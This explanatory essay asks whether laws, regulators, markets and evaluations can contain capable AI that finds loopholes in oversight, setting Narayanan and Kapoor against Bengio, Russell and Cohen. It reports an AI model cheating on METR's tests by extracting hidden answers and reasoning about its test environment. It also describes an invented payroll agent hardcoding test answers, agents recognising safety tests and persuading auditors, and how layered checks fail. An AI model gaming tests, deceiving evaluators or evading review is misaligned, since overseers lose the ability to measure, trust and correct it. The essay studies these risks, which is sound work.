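# Can existing checks and balances contain a highly capable AI system that finds loopholes in human oversight?

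## The claim that society can contain advanced AI, and what would test it

Modern societies subject nearly every powerful actor to some kind of review. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, and a minister answers to courts and voters. These checks and balances include laws, regulators, courts, auditors, the press, competitors, elections, and people who can refuse to cooperate. Many people expect them to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) too. They expect that an AI system that causes harm will face regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, much as a careless company does, and that its operators will correct it or switch it off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known defenders of relying on existing institutions.

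The objection is that a capable system pursuing a goal will search for ways to get past review. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has called a version of this the loophole principle. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio added that society developed its protections against crime to deal with humans, and that nobody knows how well they would work against a stronger intelligence.

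Here, oversight means any process by which people watch, test, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Containment means keeping the harm a system can do limited and reversible. It is a social outcome, and a technical barrier is only one way to achieve it. Bengio pointed out that even a computer with no network connection has to exchange messages with its operators, and people can be influenced. Containment also doesn't have to be perfect. Societies contain burglary without ending it, because most burglaries do limited damage and insurers can compensate for much of it.

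### How the checks work

Some checks happen in advance. A driving examiner, for example, watches a learner drive for less than an hour and infers how they will drive for years. Licences, safety tests and approvals all rest on this kind of inference. The counterpart for AI is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which developers usually run before release.

Other checks operate while an action is under way. For example, a bank holds a suspicious payment until an employee has reviewed it. This can catch conduct that nobody thought to test for, provided the employee sees the relevant facts and can still stop the payment.

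Courts, liability and the press mostly operate after harm has occurred. A builder whose wall collapses pays damages, and the prospect of paying makes other builders careful. This works only if someone can trace the harm to the builder and damages can repair it.

Society also has background limits that nobody set up to police any particular act. A shop that sells bad food loses customers to the shop next door. A clerk can refuse a manager's request to shred records, and a large fraud needs many clerks, so it has many chances to fail. This last limit weakens if software does the clerks' work or if people do not know whom they are working for. Bengio thought organised criminals would probably carry out well-paid tasks without learning that an AI was paying them.

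Bengio lists monitoring, licensing, reporting duties and audits among sensible policies for any dangerous technology, but he doubts that the present checks are enough.

### How a test comes apart from its purpose

Suppose a company's payroll program miscalculates overtime, and the company asks an AI agent to fix it. An agent is a system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Nobody at the company has time to read all the code, so the staff write two hundred test cases with known correct pay slips and tell the agent to make every test pass.

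The agent tries a change, runs the tests, keeps the change if more tests pass, and tries again. This is optimisation, which means searching among possible actions for those that score best on some measure. The number of passing tests is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which here is correct pay for every employee.

The agent could pass all the tests by repairing the overtime formula. It could also add a hidden table of the two hundred expected answers, so that the program prints the right figure for those cases and the old wrong figure for all others. The table is a loophole, a way to satisfy a rule's wording or measured test while defeating its purpose. Before the agent started work, the number of passes was a fair guide to the program's quality. Afterwards, a perfect score could mean either a repaired formula or a hidden table. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which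 holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target.

Reward hacking is the AI form of the problem, in which a system scores well on its training or test signal without doing the intended task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety testing fails, distinguishes between exploiting the visible test cases, tampering with the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting qualities that no test measures. The payroll agent could, respectively, write the hidden table, edit the testing program so that it always reports a pass, or repair the formula in code too tangled to maintain.

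Misalignment is a broader term for a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A hidden table might be a symptom of misalignment or the result of a careless instruction, and one incident is seldom enough to tell which. Misalignment does not by itself mean loss of control, because people might still control a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The case for checks and balances depends on that possibility.

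The payroll story is invented, but a real model has behaved this way. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it would complete successfully half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

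METR did detect the cheating, though. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how software and staff flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then examine. This process takes time and skilled people, and METR still could not recover a usable number.

### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on METR's November update, writes that the strongest agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Agents are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows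 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Agents also find everyday work inside AI companies harder than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools.

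This unevenness probably matters for containment, because getting past a check that returns a quick, automatic pass or fail resembles the tasks on which agents have improved most, while predicting how a judge or a journalist will react looks more like the work they still do badly.

### Three questions that people run together

People discussing containment often conflate three questions: whether a system *can* find a gap in a check, whether it *would* use the gap, and whether society would notice and fix the gap in time. Evidence on one question does not settle the others.

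METR's results are evidence about ability, at least for software tests. They also show some willingness, but willingness seems to vary a good deal with training and instructions. METR thinks the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two closely related DeepSeek models, one of which had received additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour. The model with that training exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the other. This suggests that the additional training caused the difference, but one model family under one test protocol isn't enough to establish it.

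The evidence is thinner for more dangerous behaviour. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including reward hacking, strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". The main weakness they found was that artificial experiments may not predict behaviour in real use. Their review also covers models only up to mid-2025. They rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, "weakly implausible", but a year later METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

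Fewer incidents in future tests would be ambiguous unless somebody could also show that the monitoring still works. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour and OpenAI had reported it. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because the models may have learned to evade detection.

The usual defence of institutions is that they learn, as when legislatures patch the loopholes that companies find. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written about a year after his first set of answers, Bengio accepted this description of how law develops but doubted that people would get many rounds of patching against a system smarter than the best legal team. How worrying this is depends on how much harm each round does. In the payroll example, the company finds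 the hidden table when the first employee complains, and it can pay the missing wages. Someone could accept that AI systems will find and use gaps and still expect society to cope, so long as each failure is small and people notice it quickly.

### Whether the developer or the system exploits the gap

A software vendor that writes the hidden payroll table itself to win a contract commits ordinary fraud, which courts have long dealt with. If the vendor's AI agent writes the table without the vendor's knowledge, the vendor may still be liable, but the threat of liability has not prevented the deception. Fines and prison influence what managers choose to do. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, so a penalty changes its behavior only if the developer responds by retraining or restricting it.

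How well that works depends on how far developers can steer what they build. Bengio observes that engineers design how a system learns but do not directly design its behaviour. He considers a system with a goal *G* and a safety specification *S*, an approximate description, presumably in ordinary language, of what the system must not do. There is no problem when the system can easily reach *G* without violating any reading of *S*. When the two conflict, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation that fits the letter of *S* but defeats its intention, as tax lawyers do for their clients. A developer who sincerely complies with every rule may therefore still release a system that does not comply with them.

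In practice the two kinds of exploitation mix. A developer's choices affect how visible a system's misconduct will be. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against its own written reasoning, since such training could push a model to hide its intentions. Developers also influence what outsiders can report. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that were based on confidential information. METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

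### How much rests on existing defences

Bengio's 2023 answers include a poll that separates the risk into four statements. All of them assume no structural and relevant change in regulation.

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system, one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
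- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defensive measures will protect us from catastrophe.

Writing PA, PB, PC and PD for the four probabilities, Bengio approximates the risk of catastrophe as

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that neither B nor C happens, assuming they are independent given A. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one happens. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

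Take, purely for illustration, PA = 0.5, PB = 0.4 and PC = 0.5. The middle factor is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and multiplying by PA gives 0.35. Everything else then depends on D:

| PD, the chance that existing defences hold | Resulting risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.35% |
| 0.9 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |

Starting from PD = 0.9, halving both PB and PC lowers the risk from 3.5% to 2%, while raising PD to 0.99 lowers it to 0.35%. Two people who agree about everything in A, B and C can therefore reach risk estimates that differ fiftyfold because one rates existing defences at 0.99 and the other at 0.5. Bengio recommends averaging the product over one's uncertainty, so someone who gives those two values equal weight gets a risk of about 8.9%, well above 0.35%.

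D is also the hardest of the four to estimate. It puts police, courts, regulators and security software into a single number, for an event that has never happened. Those who trust institutions can fairly object to the assumption of no regulatory change as well, since institutions do adapt when a threat appears, and the first American state laws on frontier AI are an example. No historical case can supply a value for PD. What cases can supply is evidence of how existing defences behave when a company or a machine is looking for a way past them, and how fast people respond. The same five questions apply to each:

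1. Which check were people relying on, and did it operate before, during or after the act?
2. What got past it, and did a developer or a system find the way?
3. Who noticed? A regulator who catches a breach by routine inspection is better evidence for containment than an outsider who came across it by luck, because luck implies other breaches that nobody found.
4. How long did it take, both from the first breach to its discovery and from discovery to repair?
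5. Did the repair hold? If the payroll company responds to the hidden table by writing two hundred more test cases, the agent may simply produce a longer table.

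## The case for relying on existing institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool, like electricity or the internet, whose effects may be large but depend on what companies, regulators and users do with it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, that a long chain of steps separates a new capability from an effect on society, and that people can intervene at each step.

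The argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect many of the limits on AI systems to be external, so that better technical design cannot remove them.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish it from capability. An AI system might draft better contracts than any lawyer, but it cannot bind a company until somebody gives it authority to sign. The usual fear is that as AI systems become more capable, they will gain power until people lose control of them. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from acquiring power, so they work on alignment.

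Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power that AI systems can obtain. They think training a model to behave well is a weak defence against misuse, because harm often depends on context the model lacks. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and browser protections can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such outside defences to work against misaligned systems too.

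In ordinary business, AI systems gain power because organisations give it to them, usually in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. This argument assumes that conduct in small matters predicts conduct in large ones, which is false of a system that behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this objection but call deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI also helps people detect deception. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports them only in part, because the cheating was caught but the measurement was still unreliable.

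### Oversight without constant approval

Many proposals for controlling AI require a person to approve every decision, an arrangement called a "human in the loop". Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an extreme form of oversight and expect it to fail in most settings. Reviewing every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival.

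They prefer measures that engineers already use on other complex systems. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires, the payroll agent described earlier could edit the payroll program but not the tests. An auditor could run the program on pay slips the agent had never seen. A circuit breaker would halt payments if the total wage bill jumped by more than, say, 5% in a month, and a fail-safe would restore the last working version. As long as the company can reverse each change, it can fix a mistake by correcting some pay slips. None of this requires anyone to know the agent's goals, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that control without alignment is possible and does not even seem particularly hard.

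These measures depend on someone having foreseen the type of failure. The circuit breaker in this example would miss an error that underpaid every employee by 1%. The measures also weaken as companies give agents wider permissions to get more useful work from them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the end-to-end automation of larger tasks an ever-present temptation, but they expect its risks to discourage companies from giving up too much control.

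### Do careless companies lose?

That expectation rests on the claim that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, and it was about to shut down when the essay appeared. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though it was not yet clear how much its attitude to safety would hurt the company.

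Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped companies succeed here. This is easy to accept for Cruise, because a company cannot run driverless taxis without a licence. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had Alphabet's money. A regulator was also responsible for part of the effect that they attribute to the market. Their aviation example is explicitly about regulation, since the industry has had to adopt AI under its existing safety standards because regulators can penalise companies that fall short.

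Narayanan and Kapoor also point to earlier races to the bottom. Companies in the garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and early aviation industries competed by neglecting safety, which was profitable because other people bore the harm and customers could not easily judge the danger. Inspections, liability and labelling can make companies bear the cost of that harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that the race ends once regulation does this. The history shows that societies can end such races, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people have had more than a century to develop transport safety standards, and that in the early decades of the car nobody regarded safety as the manufacturer's job.

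Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample to the idea that market discipline makes products safer. Recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. Market discipline seems to work where people can trace the damage. After a car crash, investigators can usually identify a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about what harm a recommendation feed does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

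They also admit larger exceptions. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. They concede that a sufficiently powerful company could destroy civilisation before going out of business, and that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They respond that such a concentration of power is the bigger problem, and that policy should prevent it. They acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively.

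### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

The case is much stronger if AI does not far outmatch people. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI's help. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They argue that human performance in both areas is already close to the limit that chance allows.

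The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that comes close to testing the prediction about forecasting. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same for ten leading AI systems, or bots, and compares the two on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons, where a score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

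| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means giving it about 0.25% less.

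The professionals were still slightly ahead, so these results do not refute the prediction. They do not establish equality either, because in spring the teams shared only 99 questions and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the true difference could favour either side. Geopolitics was one of 17 subject categories, and a typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The results do refute the idea that skilled people have a comfortable lead. The individual rankings are also tightening, since nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring and four did in summer.

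Other contests also show the gap between AI and human forecasters closing. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he has been working with an AI forecasting company. AI systems then held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

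In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute extrapolated from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, when teams do better, and that too few questions resembled the novel geopolitical problems that decision-makers face. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer. Its claim that Metaculus's professional forecasters have always led AI systems by a large margin no longer fits the 2026 results.

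A more serious complaint from Good Judgment is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system that mostly repeats those prices has not shown that it can forecast better than the traders. *The copier line* reports that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were given.

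If people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should catch up with them and then stop gaining. A clear AI lead over several seasons, at least on geopolitical questions, would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But their guide treats AI tools as part of human ability, so better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. A team that can consult the best AI forecaster will never fall far behind it, which makes the prediction very hard to refute. Overseers who keep up this way also depend on the reliability of their own AI tools.

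### Can AI out-persuade them?

The evidence on persuasion supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people argued for British policy positions in text conversations with members of the public. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else, and AI raised it by a further 4.6 points. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

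The AI won by volume, writing 294 words per message almost instantly while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Human slowness therefore mattered a great deal in text-based persuasion, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it is irrelevant in most areas. The results also showed that champion debaters were well short of the limit of persuasiveness.

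None of this tests the prediction, which concerns acts against self-interest, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing it in a further experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and AI by 21.3%. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, reasonably objecting that people often give to charity voluntarily.

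The debating results also don't show that AI can persuade people to make sacrifices. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a decision with more money at stake. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a charity, and neither a chatbot's advice nor a person's changed how much they gave. However, discussing a decision with an adviser is a milder test than facing a determined persuader. Whether AI can persuade people to make much larger sacrifices remains largely untested, partly because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves.

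The self-interest condition may be the wrong comparison for containment, because an inspector who approves an unsafe system seldom suffers personally for the mistake. Winning that approval is more like changing someone's mind about a policy, which AI already does better than experts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its auditors. Their participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the persuasion has to last only until the inspector signs the approval. The experiments also suggest that limiting how much an AI system may write to its reviewers, and how fast, would be a simple precaution.

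### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because they do not want policy to depend on their being right about AI. Following Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from failures. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and AI tools for defenders such as software developers. These measures would help even if the pair's view of AI is wrong. They also favour competition, open release of models and having several regulators, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

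They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that enforcement would become more draconian as building it became cheaper. If people all relied on the same few models, one leak or flaw could affect everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the kind of estimate that Bengio's formula requires, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Yet relying on resilience also means judging that existing defences will hold well enough for society to recover from early failures and learn from them. That is a safe assumption for phishing but much less safe for engineered pandemics, where Narayanan and Kapoor rely on restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, as governments already do to prevent bioterrorism.

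### The need for many hands

Another argument for existing checks is that large abuses need the help of many people who can refuse. This check doesn't require regulators to be quick or clever. David Hume observed in 1741 that even a ruler who controls his subjects by force has to win over his guards. Anthropic applies this point to AI in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Seizures of power have needed soldiers, officials, employees and citizens, and replacing them with AI could remove a check, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in their place. This safeguard is weaker than it may appear because people decide separately whether to refuse, while copies of one model are likely to all refuse or all comply, depending on how one company trained them.

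Human officials have never been certain to refuse unlawful orders. As *The Law of Constitutional Capture* explains, officials follow the rule that settles what counts as law and who counts as a leader because they expect other officials to follow it. An official can resist an unlawful order with some hope of success if they expect colleagues to resist too, but would otherwise be resisting alone. Resistance therefore depends more on what officials expect of one another than on how many of them are involved.

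*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from seizures of power to everyday government and business. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to represent them, but it would have little incentive to do so if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. Even the worst regimes of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove that dependence.

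This can happen without any AI system rebelling or exploiting a loophole. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and those that grow rich this way can use their money to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms that hand over more control. This contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that poorly controlled AI fails in the market, although both arguments start from the observation that checking everything is expensive. Who is right probably depends on the industry, for the same reason that careless carmakers suffered more than careless social media companies.

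Narayanan and Kapoor offer one reply, though their essay does not address the paper directly. They expect people to move over decades into work that machines do not yet do, especially specifying tasks and supervising AI. If so, companies and governments will need people for a long time. They take inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline seriously, and rank them above catastrophic misalignment, but they doubt that these harms would threaten humanity's existence.

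A state that stops needing its citizens' money may still represent them. Norway has drawn much of its revenue from oil for decades and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so in their account society slides towards disaster without meaningful political opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may organise before it does. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and answered that economic pressure would also shape the politics and culture through which people might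 resist. Jedlička gives good reason to think the slide is not automatic, but he does not show that the opposition would win, and he expects serious conflict. A strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers, so workers would have to act early, when the harm is hardest to see.

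## Why review itself can become what a capable system works against

Narayanan and Kapoor's case assumes that a check stays about as good as it was when people designed it. Russell, Bengio and others doubt this, because a capable system may search for whatever gets past the check. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rules and tests are proxies. They cover the conduct that their authors foresaw and could measure.
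2. Developers who select a system for passing a test select for anything that passes, whether or not the test's authors would have approved of it.
3. The more capable the search, the more it turns up ways of passing that nobody intended.
4. Review that works on weak systems may therefore fail on strong ones.

A capable system can work against review without malice. Russell writes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a catastrophe needs only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify completely and correctly what they want. People supply the objective, and the machine doesn't have to become conscious or invent its own goals. Scientific American, reporting on the incidents of 2026, likewise concluded that an agent with a broad goal and real-world access can cause damage without its own agenda.

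*Extinction Risks from AI*, a 2024 paper, presents a stronger version of the last step, in which restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent fail by default because it can manage the people around it in detail. This is easy to accept for an agent of unlimited power, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether next year's models will be powerful enough to defeat their restrictions.

### The loophole principle

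Russell's loophole principle, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is that if a machine is intelligent enough and has an incentive to bring about some outcome, people will generally fail to write prohibitions that keep it from that outcome or something equivalent in effect. They fail because a prohibition blocks one route to the outcome but leaves the machine with an incentive to find another.

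One of the book's examples is Robbie, a robot that serves only its owner, Harriet. Even if the law could stop Robbie from stealing, Russell expects it to find countless legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, which would become intolerable on a large scale. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a critical review on his blog Overcoming Bias. Russell thinks people mostly leave such loopholes alone because they either understand the moral principle behind a rule or lack the ingenuity to find the loophole.

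If that is right, some laws work partly because few people look for their gaps. A benefits rule might survive for decades with an obvious flaw because no claimant has read all the regulations. Software that reads them all in a minute would remove that protection without anyone changing the law.

Drafting better rules helps only to a limited extent. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether to run small programs that an AI assistant writes. A program must never open a safe, must not reveal which of two secret memos it was given, and must eventually answer every customer. A program that has kept the safe closed so far might still open it later, so applying even these simple rules means reasoning about everything the program could ever do. This difficulty remains even if the tools and the rules never change.

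The theorem is less damaging to oversight than its title suggests. A gatekeeper can refuse every program it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones. But this gives users a reason to press for looser rules whenever the gatekeeper refuses a useful program.

### What companies do with laws

Bengio compares AI systems with corporations, which find loopholes all the time. More powerful corporations find more of them and can also change the laws by lobbying. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with several colleagues, develops the comparison. A company's reward is profit, which society intends it to maximise within the law. But the company may use a loophole, as in legal tax avoidance, or break the law where nobody can detect it. Using a loophole resembles reward hacking. Influencing the legal process itself is closer to reward tampering, in which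 an AI system interferes with the process that determines its reward.

In tax law, people both exploit loopholes and lobby to create them. *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017. The tax law passed that year also gave a special break to oil and gas investment partnerships, which Schneier gives as an example of a deliberate loophole. Institutions subject to this kind of lobbying may not learn from their mistakes, because the lobbying influences the process that is supposed to repair the rules.

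The comparison with companies is imperfect. Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, points out that laws work on human minds and that people decide what a company does. An AI agent may have no one inside it who could fear prison or go to the police, so experience with companies may lead us to underestimate the problem. But a large company owns property, employs lobbyists and can sue, while an agent has only the resources and access that people give it or that it obtains itself. States have also kept working despite a great deal of tax avoidance.

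Bengio acknowledges that many weaker people can restrain a stronger one by joining together, as they do in a democracy. He thinks this works because most humans have similar intelligence. If a system is much more intelligent than people, he expects even a slight difference between its objective and their intentions to have larger effects.

### Safety tests that an agent can recognise

In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell applied this kind of reasoning to safety testing in an article for the journal *Science*. The article covers long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that developers design to choose the plans that best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Testers want to know whether such an agent would escape human control if it had the chance, but CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley research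 centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that finding out may mean giving the agent that chance.

If testers give an agent a real opportunity to evade oversight, it might take it and succeed, but if they only simulate one, the agent might notice. In an October 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen said it would not take a genius to work out that developers deploy only the agents that pass. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, compares an agent's behavior during testing to how people behave in job interviews.

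Cohen warns that a test that relies on deceiving the agent could work on every leading model for years, and be the subject of hundreds of papers reporting its success, then fail on the first agent able to see through it. Researchers could not predict that failure from the long record of passed tests, because none of the earlier agents could detect the deception.

Testers have some ways to deal with a system that can recognise tests. They can offer it real but small opportunities, such as access to an account holding £50, although good behaviour with £50 may not predict good behaviour with £50 million. They can also examine the system's reasoning as well as its behaviour. METR was able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning about its test environment, so the model's recognition of the test was visible to testers. Finally, an agent that is never sure whether it is being tested has a reason to behave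 well everywhere, but only until it meets an opportunity that it knows no tester could have staged.

The five researchers recommended that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once someone knew how to show such an agent was safe. He accepted that the ban would also block some harmless systems. A ban would need a legal definition and some proxy for capability, so it would face the same difficulty as the tests. A company could design its next model to fall just below the threshold.

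### The arithmetic of layered checks

Defenders of institutions can reply that a harmful plan usually has to get past more than one check. A company's reviewers might miss it, but an auditor, a regulator, a bank or a journalist could still stop it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how these checks combine.

Suppose there are five checks, each of which misses one bad plan in ten, and that they fail independently of one another. The chance that all five miss the same plan is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. But suppose a system can try 100,000 different plans at no cost. The chance that at least one passes is

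1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that every attempt also carries a 1% chance that somebody catches the system and stops it for good. Write *s* for the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* for the chance that it ends in a permanent stop. Any other attempt leaves things as they were, and the system tries again. All that matters is whether success or the permanent stop comes first, so the chance of ever succeeding is

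s / (s + d) = 0.00001 / 0.01001 ≈ 0.1%

This holds however many attempts the system makes.

The result depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose all five reviewers rely on the same incomplete report, so that one bad plan in 100 gets past all of them. Then *s* is 1%, the same as *d*, and the chance of ever succeeding rises to 50%. Each reviewer might still miss only one bad plan in ten, so testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

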